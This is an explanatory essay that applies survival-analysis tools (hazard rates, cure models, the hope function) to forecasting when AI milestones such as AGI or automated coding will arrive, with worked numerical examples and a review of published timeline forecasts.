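# Forecasting when, rather than whether, AI capability milestones arrive

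## What does it mean to forecast when something will happen?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will first reach some level of ability, such as doing any job that people now do remotely or matching the best human experts at nearly every mental task. Governments, companies and researchers plan around these forecasts. Many forecasters are confident that the ability will come but disagree by decades about when. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as the midpoint of his estimate for the full automation of remote work. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes both in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay in which he argues that nearly everyone should spread their belief over a wide range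 of years.

A milestone here means a defined AI capability or achievement whose arrival people can recognise and date. "Will AI do X by 2030?" and "Will AI ever do X?" can each be answered with a single probability. "When will AI do X?" needs a whole distribution, which gives a share of probability to every possible date and a share to never. The distribution also answers the first two questions. Adding up the shares through the end of 2030 gives the probability by 2030, and adding up everything except the share for never gives the probability that AI ever does X. But those two probabilities are not enough to work out the distribution. Two forecasters may both say 60% by 2030 and 95% eventually, while the first expects most of the remaining 35 points in 2031 and the second spreads them over the rest of the century. That difference would matter to someone planning a five-year project.

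Medical forecasting has the same problem. Soleimani, Hensman and Saria (2017), in *Scalable Joint Models for Reliable Uncertainty-Aware Event Prediction*, wanted to warn hospital staff of septic shock. A common method labels each moment in a patient's record 1 if the event is likely within a fixed number of hours and 0 if not. They point out that these labels discard the difference between an event at the start of the window and one near its end, so they modelled the time to the event instead.

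### The vocabulary of arrival times

The statistical study of the time until an event is called survival analysis because the first event it dealt with was death. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) traces it to a table of London deaths that John Graunt published in 1662 and to Edmond Halley, who used a similar table to price annuities in 1693. The event can be anything that happens at a particular time, such as a customer cancelling a subscription or a coma patient waking up. For an AI milestone, "survival" means only that the milestone has not arrived yet.

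The arrival time, T, is the time from the day of the forecast until the milestone. It is uncertain, and it may be infinite, since the milestone may never come. Chen warns that one has to be exact about the starting date. Under this definition, "ten years" means 2033 in a forecast made in 2023 and 2036 in one made in 2026.

The cumulative probability, F(t), is the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. The survival probability, S(t), is the probability that it has not. In symbols:

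F(t) = P(T ≤ t)  and  S(t) = P(T > t) = 1 − F(t)

F starts at 0 and never decreases. Its slope at time t is the density f(t), the probability per unit of time that today's forecast places around that date.

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the milestone arrives now, given that it has not arrived yet. It equals f(t) divided by S(t). *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, compares it to a car's speedometer, where a reading of 45 miles an hour describes only the current instant and may change in the next. Because it is a rate, like speed, it can be larger than 1, which a probability cannot. A constant hazard of 2 a year would mean an average wait of six months.

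Survival follows from the hazard in a few steps. During a very short time dt, the survival probability shrinks by the part that the hazard removes, h(t) × S(t) × dt. Dividing by S(t) shows that the logarithm of S falls at exactly the rate h(t). Since S is 1 at the start, adding up the hazard from now until t gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If a milestone has a chance h₁ of arriving in the first year and, if it doesn't, a chance h₂ of arriving in the second, the chance that it has not arrived after two years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). Each further year adds a factor. These yearly chances, called hazards, determine the whole distribution of arrival years and can be calculated from it. If the milestone has not arrived after t years, the chance that it arrives in the next Δ years is 1 − S(t + Δ)/S(t), where S(t) is the chance, at the outset, that it takes longer than t years.

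Several summaries come from the same curve. The median is the time when F reaches 50%, and it does not exist if F levels off below that. The mode is the most likely date, where the density peaks. The mean is the average arrival time, which equals the area under S and is infinite if "never" has any probability. The 80% interval runs from when F passes 10% to when it passes 90%, so there is a one-in-five chance that the milestone falls outside it.

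Not every forecast is reported with an 80% interval. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives two dates in brackets after each median, the 25th and 75th percentiles, which enclose only the middle half of the forecast. A reader who mistakes this range for an 80% interval will think the forecasters are more certain than they are. In early 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) placed 1.7% of their probability beyond December 2199, the latest date the question allows. That 1.7% covers both very late arrival and no arrival at all.

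An event is right-censored when we know only that it had not happened by the time observation stopped. The name comes from the time axis, where the missing times lie to the right. In Chen's example, a coma patient who is still unconscious when the study ends is a censored case. Dropping such patients from the data would be a mistake, because they may have traits that make waking slow or impossible. Every AI milestone that has not arrived is right-censored today, since T is longer than the wait so far by an unknown amount. An event is interval-censored when we know only that it happened between two dates. If evaluators find an ability in a model in September that no model had in March, and nobody tested in between, we know only that the milestone arrived sometime in those six months.

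### Constant, falling and rising hazards

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, which produces the exponential distribution. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the integral of the hazard is 0.1t, so S(t) = exp(−0.1t). The median, where S(t) equals one half, is ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 years. The cumulative probability by year 10 is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. This is less than ten times 10% because each year's hazard applies only to the probability that is still left. The mean is 10 years, and the 80% interval runs from about 1 year to 23.

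Under a constant hazard, a milestone is more likely to arrive in an earlier year than in a later one. At a rate of 0.1 per year, the chance as of today that it arrives in the first year is 9.5%, and the chance that it arrives in the eleventh is only 3.5%, because it will probably have arrived before then. But a forecaster who reaches the end of year 10 without seeing the milestone, and who still believes the rate is 0.1, will again give a 9.5% chance to the year ahead.

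The Weibull distribution lets the hazard change. Random's *The Weibull Distribution* (Random is an online course in probability) gives its formulas, in which b sets the scale and k the shape:

S(t) = exp(−(t/b)ᵏ)  and  h(t) = k tᵏ⁻¹ / bᵏ

The hazard falls over time when k is below 1, rises when k is above 1, and stays constant when k = 1, which is the exponential case. A single product's hazard can both fall and rise over its life. NIST describes a "bathtub" curve in which the failure rate is high at first because of manufacturing defects, then drops and stays level for most of the product's life, then climbs as materials wear out.

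A falling hazard would suit a forecaster who believes the ability behind an AI milestone is either close to present methods or very far from them, while a rising hazard would suit one who believes the necessary inputs are still accumulating. The figures below use the formulas with b set to 10 years.

| Shape | Hazard at year 1 | Hazard at year 10 | Arrived by year 1 | By year 10 | By year 20 | Median | 80% interval |
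|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, falling | 0.16 | 0.05 | 27% | 63% | 76% | 4.8 years | 0.1 to 53 years |
| k = 1, constant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 63% | 86% | 6.9 years | 1 to 23 years |
| k = 2, rising | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1% | 63% | 98% | 8.3 years | 3 to 15 years |

Three forecasters with these beliefs would all be certain that the milestone will eventually arrive, and would give the same probability that it arrives within ten years. But their probabilities for the coming year differ by up to a factor of 27. If ten years passed without the milestone, the first would give it a 5% chance of arriving in the eleventh year, the second 10% and the third 19%.

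### What goes wrong with a single year

Most public forecasts give a single year. That would leave out little besides the width of a symmetrical distribution, but distributions of arrival times are rarely symmetrical. The milestone cannot arrive before today, and it can always arrive later than anyone expected, so the distribution tends to be right-skewed, with a steep left side and a long right tail. As a result, its mode, median and mean differ.

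One of Random's exercises shows how far apart the mean, median and mode can be. A device's lifetime has a Weibull distribution with shape k = 1.2 and scale b = 1,000 hours, which gives a mean of 941 hours. The median is 737 hours and the mode is only 225. If every hundred hours stood for a year and the device's failure for a milestone, the most likely date would be a little over two years away, the median more than seven and the mean more than nine. Three people with this same belief could name three different years and appear to disagree. The chance that the milestone has arrived by the most likely date is only 15%, and the most likely single year, the third, has a probability of 7.5%.

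Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading forecaster of early dates, has published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord reports it, the most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. The probability of arrival is 28% in the present US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Ord's own distribution, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

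Ord objects to reducing Kokotajlo's curve to "four years" because almost anyone would take that to mean something like three to five years, and many people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event has not happened. *AI 2027* was written when 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median but an illustrative early date, yet many media outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Ord expects some people to count it as a failed prediction.

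Some apparent disagreements about dates may come from the same habit. One person stresses that the world could change within a few years, and another that ten to twenty years is more likely. On the Weibull curve from the last example, the chance of arrival is 21% within three years and 27% between ten and twenty years, so both are right. This cannot account for all of the disagreement, since Kokotajlo's and Ord's medians are eight years apart, even allowing for the difficulty of comparing their different milestones.

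### A milestone needs a test that fixes its date

The mathematics above assumes that the milestone arrives on a definite day, T, and that people can tell which day it was. This is doubtful for the most discussed milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI with the full breadth of human mental ability. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. From the valley, hikers can see that their route leads into the cloud and out above it, and they pack ropes and cameras accordingly. On the way up they notice a faint haze, then see only ten metres ahead, then nine, and cannot agree on when they entered the cloud. The idea of being "inside the cloud" was sound, but it was more useful for planning in the valley than at the cloud's edge.

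If forecasters define arrival differently enough to shift its date by two years, the difference matters a great deal when the median forecast is three years away, but hardly at all when the distribution is spread over half a century.

In September 2026, someone who had forecast "AGI by 2026" could not say whether the forecast had come true. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

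Forecasters can define a milestone with a test instead of a word. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and proposed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Such a rule can yield a date if it also specifies whether one system must do all eight. Forecasters also need to specify the test conditions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the AI must work out for itself, when it ran on the standard software. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, so it would have reached a milestone of "95% on ARC-AGI-3" only with the adapter.

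Metaculus keeps separate questions for a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one. In 2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for the first and November 2030 for the second, so the choice of definition alone moved the median by about three years. Even a test tied to a named prize can fail to produce a date. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) concerned a contest in which machines try to pass for human in conversation, and Metaculus eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

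Payments between companies have also depended on how AGI is defined. Under terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified AGI. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, published in April 2026, replaced that condition with a fixed end date. The payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Willison (2026) reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. In the announcement, OpenAI presented the new terms' greater predictability as an advantage to both companies.

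## How can one be sure that something will happen and unsure when?

Nearly everyone is certain they will die but cannot say in which decade. The evidence that all people die is overwhelming, but it barely narrows down when any one person will die.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to come eventually but cannot confidently predict a year. Two of its members could move their dates by decades without changing their minds about whether AGI would come. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2027 at the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. Eli Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in January 2026.

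### A share for never and a distribution for the rest

Statisticians separate whether an event will happen from when it will happen using a method from cancer research. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace it to Boag, who in 1949 analysed the records of 121 women with breast cancer. Boag assumed that treatment had permanently cured some of them and that the others' survival times followed a lognormal distribution, a right-skewed curve in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. In 1952, Berkson and Gage published a version that assumed a constant hazard for the uncured patients. Amico and Van Keilegom (2017), in *Cure models in survival analysis*, review the many uses of these mixture cure models since then. Economists apply them to unemployed people, some of whom never find another job, and engineers apply them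 to machines, some of which never fail.

For an AI milestone the model is

F(t) = (1 − c) G(t)

where c is the never-share and G(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t if it ever arrives at all. G climbs to 1, so F levels off at 1 − c, the eventual probability. In a hospital, c is a proportion of patients. For a milestone that can happen only once, it is a degree of belief.

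Suppose a forecaster sets c at 10% and chooses a lognormal G with a median of 12 years and a sigma of 1.2. Sigma measures the spread of the logarithm, and a value of 1.2 puts about two-thirds of G between 4 and 40 years. Year 5 corresponds to ln(5/12)/1.2 = −0.73 on a standard bell curve, which has 23% of its area below that point. The probability by year 5 is therefore 90% of 23%, or 21%. The overall median is the time when F reaches 50%, which requires G to reach 0.5/0.9, or 56%, and that takes 14 years.

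The 90th percentile is infinite because F approaches 90% but never reaches it. This means the forecaster cannot give an 80% interval that ends on a date, though the middle half of the distribution runs from 6 to 38 years. The mean is also infinite, although the average wait is 25 years if the milestone arrives.

The next figures keep sigma at 1.2 and change the other two inputs.

| Never-share | Median if it arrives | Arrived by year 5 | Overall median | Arrives ever |
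|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 years | 23% | 12 years | 100% |
| 10% | 12 years | 21% | 14 years | 90% |
| 30% | 12 years | 16% | 24 years | 70% |
| 60% | 12 years | 9% | none | 40% |
| 10% | 24 years | 9% | 28 years | 90% |

Raising the never-share lowers the whole curve by the same factor but doesn't change the relative odds of any two dates. Doubling the median of G makes every date twice as far away but doesn't change the probability that the event eventually happens. So "whether" and "when" are separate inputs, and different evidence can bear on each. In Amico and Van Keilegom's version, one set of patient traits determines the chance of cure and another, possibly overlapping, set determines the timing. Likewise, a proof that no computer could do some task would change c, while doubling chip production would mainly change G.

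Ignoring the share of cases in which the event never happens also distorts estimates of when it happens in the others. Amico and Van Keilegom simulated 250 datasets of 300 patients each, with about 32% of the patients cured, and fitted a standard survival model that didn't allow for cure. The model overestimated the baseline survival curve and gave badly wrong estimates of how patients' traits affected the timing.

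### Early data cannot reveal the never-share

Two rows of the table give the same 9% by year 5, one because the milestone will probably never come and the other because it will probably come late. Two forecasts can match much more closely than that. Suppose a second forecaster has a never-share of 40%, a median of 7 years and a sigma of 0.87. For the first ten years, this forecaster's cumulative probabilities stay within two percentage points of those in the worked example, and both forecasts reach 21% at year 5 and 40% at year 10. With curves this close, a ten-year trial of a few hundred patients would hardly be enough to determine which was right. The forecasts separate later. By year 50 the one in the worked example has reached 79% and the second 59%, and they eventually level off at 90% and 60%.

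Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. A patient who has not relapsed when a study ends may be cured or may relapse later, and the record looks the same in both cases. Researchers therefore look for a plateau, a long stretch at the end of the survival curve in which many patients remain under observation and no more events occur. Amico and Van Keilegom describe 286 breast cancer patients whose curve levelled off at around 60% for about 2,770 days, which they consider a strong sign of cure. Boag's data were less clear, because although almost no deaths occurred after 90 months, one woman died at 120.6 months. From the height of that curve, Maller and colleagues estimate that 30% of the women were cured, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%.

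*Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2026) proposes that researchers should trust a plateau only if uncured patients have a small chance, such as 1%, of an event after the study ends. A study that stops sooner counts too many late cases as cures. By the 1% standard, the worked example would need 196 years of observation, when G reaches 99%.

Even a long plateau in a survival curve can wrongly suggest that some subjects are "cured", meaning they will never have the event. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 subjects whose hazard rose and fell in waves. All of them would eventually have had the event, so the true cured share was zero. When observation ended between times 2 and 3, the curves flattened at about 55%, and the standard tests indicated both a cured group and sufficient follow-up. When observation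 ended between times 6 and 7, the apparent cured share fell to about 25%, and the tests again indicated both. Putter and Andersen concede that the curve looks contrived, but a hazard that comes in waves is plausible for AI, whose history includes periods when funding fell and progress stalled.

Leukaemia trials show the problem in real patients. In *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up*, Othus, Bansal and colleagues fitted mixture cure models twice to each of six trials, first with the data available when the results came out and then with longer follow-up. The early data gave a higher estimate of average survival than the later data in four trials and a lower estimate in one. In the remaining trial, the estimate of cure hardly changed. Six trials are too few to establish how large the error usually is, but one would expect the four overestimates if the early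 fits had counted some patients who later died as cured.

An AI milestone provides less evidence than any of these trials. It is a single case, still censored, and there are no other cases whose outcomes could form a plateau. The record so far is therefore compatible with almost any never-share, if the forecaster chooses a suitable G.

The forecaster therefore has to take the never-share from another source, as doctors sometimes do with the cured share. The "informed" approach in *Mixture Cure Models in Oncology* (Felizzi, Paracha and colleagues, 2021) takes it from patient registries or expert opinion when a trial has not run long enough to show it. Felizzi and colleagues advise trying several values, and they could discard extreme ones because those fitted the trial data badly. Someone forecasting AI can also try several values, but has no such data to rule any of them out. A published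 forecast should therefore state the never-share separately, with the reasons for it, so that readers can substitute their own.

### What would happen instead

Putter and Andersen also object to the idea of cure, and would rather ask what happens to patients who do not relapse. Among 1,406 bone marrow transplant recipients with acute myeloid leukaemia, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model that treated those deaths as censoring estimated that 87% of patients over 30 were cured, against 84% of younger ones. Putter and Andersen counted death as a competing event instead, and attributed the difference to the older patients being much more likely to die in remission, so that fewer of them lived long enough to relapse.

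The probability that an AI milestone never arrives covers two possibilities. The ability may be beyond any technology people could build, which is already either true or false. Or the ability may be achievable, but something such as a permanent ban or the end of civilisation may happen before anyone achieves it.

A fixed c suits the first part, but the second depends on which of two events comes first. Suppose the milestone has a constant hazard a, and some event that would permanently prevent it has a constant hazard b. The chance that the preventing event comes first is b/(a + b). With a at 5% a year and b at 0.5%, that is 9%. If progress is slower and a is only 2%, it rises to 20%, because the preventing event has more years in which to occur before the milestone. "Whether" and "when" are therefore not fully independent, and someone who moves the expected date decades later should usually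 raise the never-share a little.

### Reasons to expect that it will come

The most common argument for a high eventual probability is that human brains exist. A brain is a physical object that does everything human-level AI would have to do, so no law of nature forbids building one. The argument is strong, but it shows only that human-level AI is possible, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain. It also doesn't cover an AI that outperforms every human at every task, because no living thing does that.

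A second argument is that engineers can try many routes and need only one to work. They might extend today's methods, invent new ways for machines to learn, or copy the brain in detail. Amico and Van Keilegom describe another kind of cure model, the promotion time model, which fits this argument well. In its original setting, a treated patient has an unknown number of surviving cancer cells, and the cancer returns when the first of them grows into a tumour. The survival curve is

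S(t) = exp(−θ Q(t))

For AI, θ is the expected number of routes that would eventually work, and Q is the distribution of dates for each. The never-share, the chance that no route works, is exp(−θ). It is 10% when θ is 2.3 and 1% when θ is 4.6.

More routes also bring the date forward, because the milestone arrives when the first route succeeds. If each route's date follows the lognormal distribution in the worked example, with a median of 12 years, then 2.3 expected routes give an overall median of 6.4 years, and 4.6 give 3.5 years. So a forecaster who is nearly certain of the milestone because there are many ways to reach it should also expect it sooner. The usual reply is that the routes are not independent, since they may all need the same chips or run into the same unsolved problem. If there is a 10% chance of a shared obstacle that nobody can ever overcome, the probability that the milestone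 never arrives cannot fall below 10%, however many routes there are.

The third argument is that governments and companies have strong reasons to keep investing, which could keep the hazard above some fixed level. If the hazard never falls below that level, even a low one, the milestone is certain to arrive. At 1% a year, the chance of arrival is 63% within a century and 95% within three. The never-share can be above zero only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. For a never-share of 10%, that sum is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. But it is a large assumption that the hazard will stay above a fixed level forever, because investors can lose patience and investment can't produce a milestone that is impossible.

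### Reasons to keep a share for never

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues use computational complexity theory to argue that engineers could not feasibly create human-level AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer with excellent learning methods and free access to examples of human behaviour, who wants to find a program that behaves like a person. They prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient method can solve this problem in general, even if the program has to match human behaviour only slightly better than chance. As the problem grows, solving it would soon take too long on any conceivable computer. They accept that human-level AI is possible in principle, so the existence of brains does not refute their argument.

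Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof unjustifiably assumes the examples can follow almost any pattern, including one chosen to be as hard as possible to learn. Real human behaviour has a structure that a particular learning system may be well suited to pick up. The reply seems logically sound to me, since a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that occur.

Many milestones also ask for good performance at a task and do not require the AI to behave like a person at all.

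Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue more broadly in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings, produces human intelligence, and that no mathematics can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. They conclude that machines will never match human intelligence or master human language. Critics usually reply that engineers can match what a system does without modelling how it works, as aircraft designers did without copying birds. Chatbots that converse on almost any subject also count against the prediction about language, though Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a machine can produce fluent text without having mastered the language.

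A ban would add to the never-share only if it lasted forever, in every country and through changes of government, while chips kept getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient. A ban that lasts twenty years delays the milestone, so it belongs in G, as do wars and pandemics that civilisation survives. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Some such catastrophes would still leave people able to build AI.

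Together, these arguments support a never-share well above zero, but they fall far short of making "never" the most likely outcome for milestones that people already meet. Tom Davidson likewise reserved some probability for AGI being impossible when he estimated its arrival date from how long people have been trying to build it. The never-share also depends on how the milestone is worded. "AI can do 99% of remote jobs" and "AI has replaced people in 99% of remote jobs" may have quite different never-shares, because the law could reserve some jobs for humans indefinitely.

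### How wide the published forecasts are

Ord's Forethought essay gives two reasons for a broad distribution of dates. First, well-informed people disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that experts whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to have judged the question better. Second, many of those experts have broad distributions themselves, including Kokotajlo, whose 80% interval spans more than two decades.

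In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each drew a curve for when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were about 4, 13 and 40 years away, but Ord points out that the curves had the same skewed shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks mixing the three would be a reasonable choice for a reader. Kokotajlo's curve has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Epoch AI also collected a set of leading forecasts in 2023, and these were even wider, with every 80% interval spanning at least 50 years.

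Ord's distribution, with its 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, is similar to the worked example with a 10% never-share. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance within five years, close to the example's 21%. The example's 10th percentile is just under 3 years, and its cumulative probability reaches 87% at year 100. An 80% interval that ends on a date also limits the never-share, because at most 10% of the probability can lie beyond that date, and this has to cover both "very late" and "never". Ord and Kokotajlo are therefore at least 90% confident that their milestones will arrive, though their intervals don't show how the remaining probability is split between those two outcomes.

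The more recent *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts that a narrower milestone is quite close. This milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
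| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The forecasts' 10th percentiles lie within five months of one another and their medians within about two years, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Judgement matters most in the late part of the curve, where data help least. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems.

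These forecasts also deliberately leave out some of the probability that the milestone never arrives. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, an assumption that had not been clear before. Its curves therefore exclude bans and deliberate slowdowns, which must be added back in to estimate the probability that the milestone actually arrives by some date.

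The dates moved again in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole staff of human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's earlier curve had put the chance of that second milestone by 2028 at 27%.

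The revision partly supports Ord's case for broad distributions. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now inferred from METR's report. The group's distributions had been too narrow about the near future, however wide they were for later decades. But the revision also shows the limit of using expert disagreement to argue for breadth, since evidence that moves many experts in the same direction should narrow the range.

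That has happened only in part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody tried to slow AI development and still nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also notes that when AI progress speeds up further progress, small differences in the rate of acceleration can make large differences to the date.

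## What should another year without the milestone do to the forecast?

Suppose someone is searching a desk with eight drawers for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out how the searcher's expectations should change as they open one empty drawer after another.

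The easiest way to see the answer is to treat the remaining 20% as two more places outside the desk, each as likely as a drawer. That makes ten places. After four empty drawers, six places remain and four of them are in the desk, so the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%. The chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers only three places remain, and both chances are one third. For n drawers, a starting probability p and i empty drawers, the formulas are

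P(in the desk) = p(n − i)/(n − pi)  and  P(in the next drawer) = p/(n − pi)

Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope functions. Long-term hope falls with every empty drawer unless p is 1. Sherlock Holmes, searching six plaster busts for a pearl, was certain that one of them contained it, so his long-term hope never fell.

Few people get this right. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students one question about long-term hope and one about short-term hope. Of the 61, 35 correctly said that long-term hope falls and 27 that short-term hope rises, but only 12 said both, and nobody who had to give numbers got them right. On 81 of the 122 answer forms, the student kept one of the probabilities constant. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" one wrote. Falk and colleagues suspect that statistics courses are partly to blame, because students learn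 that past coin tosses don't affect the next one and then wrongly apply that lesson to searching a desk.

When a new group saw a picture of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 18 of 54 solved the problem. None of the 54 then solved an equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus that might have stopped running. This is discouraging for AI forecasting, which resembles the bus problem more than the desk problem.

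### From drawers to years

For an AI milestone, years take the place of drawers, and the never-share takes the place of the chance that the letter is somewhere else. With a never-share c and a distribution G for the date if the milestone arrives, the eventual probability after t empty years is

(1 − c)(1 − G(t)) / [c + (1 − c)(1 − G(t))]

In the earlier worked example, with a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives and a median of 12 years if it does, ten years without it lower the probability that it ever arrives from 90% to 83%. The chance of arrival in the coming year rises from 1.7% at the start to a peak of nearly 6% after about four years without the milestone, then falls to 4.7% after ten and 3.3% after twenty.

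*An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked when such a peak would come for an AI takeoff, meaning AI that rapidly improves itself. The writer expected the chance of a takeoff within the next ten years to grow as technology advanced, and wondered whether it would ever start to shrink. A commenter applied the hope function to the creation of AI, starting with a 90% probability that AI was possible and spreading its date evenly over 2000 to 2100. By 2011 the probability had fallen only to 89%. If AI still did not exist, it would be 82% in 2050, 47% in 2090 and 15% in 2098.

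The commenter then tried other distributions. One was a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years. Another assumed that AI needed a single breakthrough, with a constant hazard and an average wait of 50 years. A third assumed that AI needed five breakthroughs in succession, each with an average wait of 10 years. The table also applies these assumptions to the post's original question.

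| Date if AI is possible | AI ever, seen from 2011 | From 2050 | From 2080 | AI within ten years, seen from 2011 | From 2050 | From 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 2000–2100 | 89% | 82% | 64% | 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Bell curve | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.2% | 56% | 1% |
| One stage | 88% | 77% | 65% | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| Five stages | 90% | 80% | 47% | 5% | 28% | 21% |

So the answer to the post depends on the model. The ten-year chance falls from the first day in the one-stage model, but rises until the 2050s in the five-stage model. Belief in AI eventually falls faster with five stages than with one, because long and short waits partly cancel out across the five stages. The total wait then has a standard deviation of 22 years instead of 50. By 2080, about 90% of the possible dates have passed in the five-stage model, compared with 80% in the one-stage model.

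The numbers support the commenter's conclusion that AI's failure to appear should weaken belief in it only a little, unless the believer had been very confident of an early date. But the bell curve also shows a weakness of the method. Belief drops from 82% to 1% in thirty years because the model allows only two explanations for the long wait: AI is impossible, or it is about to arrive very late by the curve's standards. A sensible forecaster would suspect long before 2080 that the curve itself was wrong.

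The five-stage model also assumes that nobody can tell how many stages are complete. A forecaster who knew that three of the five breakthroughs had happened would expect to wait another 20 years on average, whatever the date.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

Suppose a forecaster is sure that the milestone will arrive but does not know how fast the field is moving. The forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.02 a year, so the expected hazard is 0.11.

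Ten years pass without the milestone. That had a probability of exp(−2), or 14%, at the fast rate and exp(−0.2), or 82%, at the slow one. By Bayes' rule the weight on the fast rate is now 0.135/(0.135 + 0.819), which is also about 14%. The expected hazard has fallen to

0.142 × 0.2 + 0.858 × 0.02 = 0.046

So the near-term chance has more than halved, the opposite of what happens with the desk. It fell only because the forecaster now thinks the slower of the two possible rates is more likely; both rates are constant over time.

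This effect also appears in machine failures. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes Proschan's study of air conditioners on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. The failures on each plane were consistent with a constant rate, but when Proschan pooled them, the rate appeared to fall over time because some planes had higher rates than others. When two constant rates are combined, the overall rate keeps falling towards the lower one, according to *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015). The same arithmetic applies to an AI milestone, even though the planes had different rates and a milestone has only one true rate.

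A single formula covers both the desk and the two rates. If no other news comes in, the expected hazard changes at a rate equal to

(average growth of the hazard across the hypotheses) − (variance of the hazard across the hypotheses)

With two constant rates, the first term is zero. The variance is 0.09², or 0.0081, so the expected hazard drops from 0.11 to about 0.102 in the first year. In the desk example, the hazard climbs steeply if the letter is there, because fewer drawers are left, and this outweighs the doubt about whether it is there at all. A forecaster who says that AI "must be closer now, since we have waited so long" therefore needs a reason other than the wait itself to think that the hazard is growing, such as accumulating chips or a shrinking list of unsolved problems.

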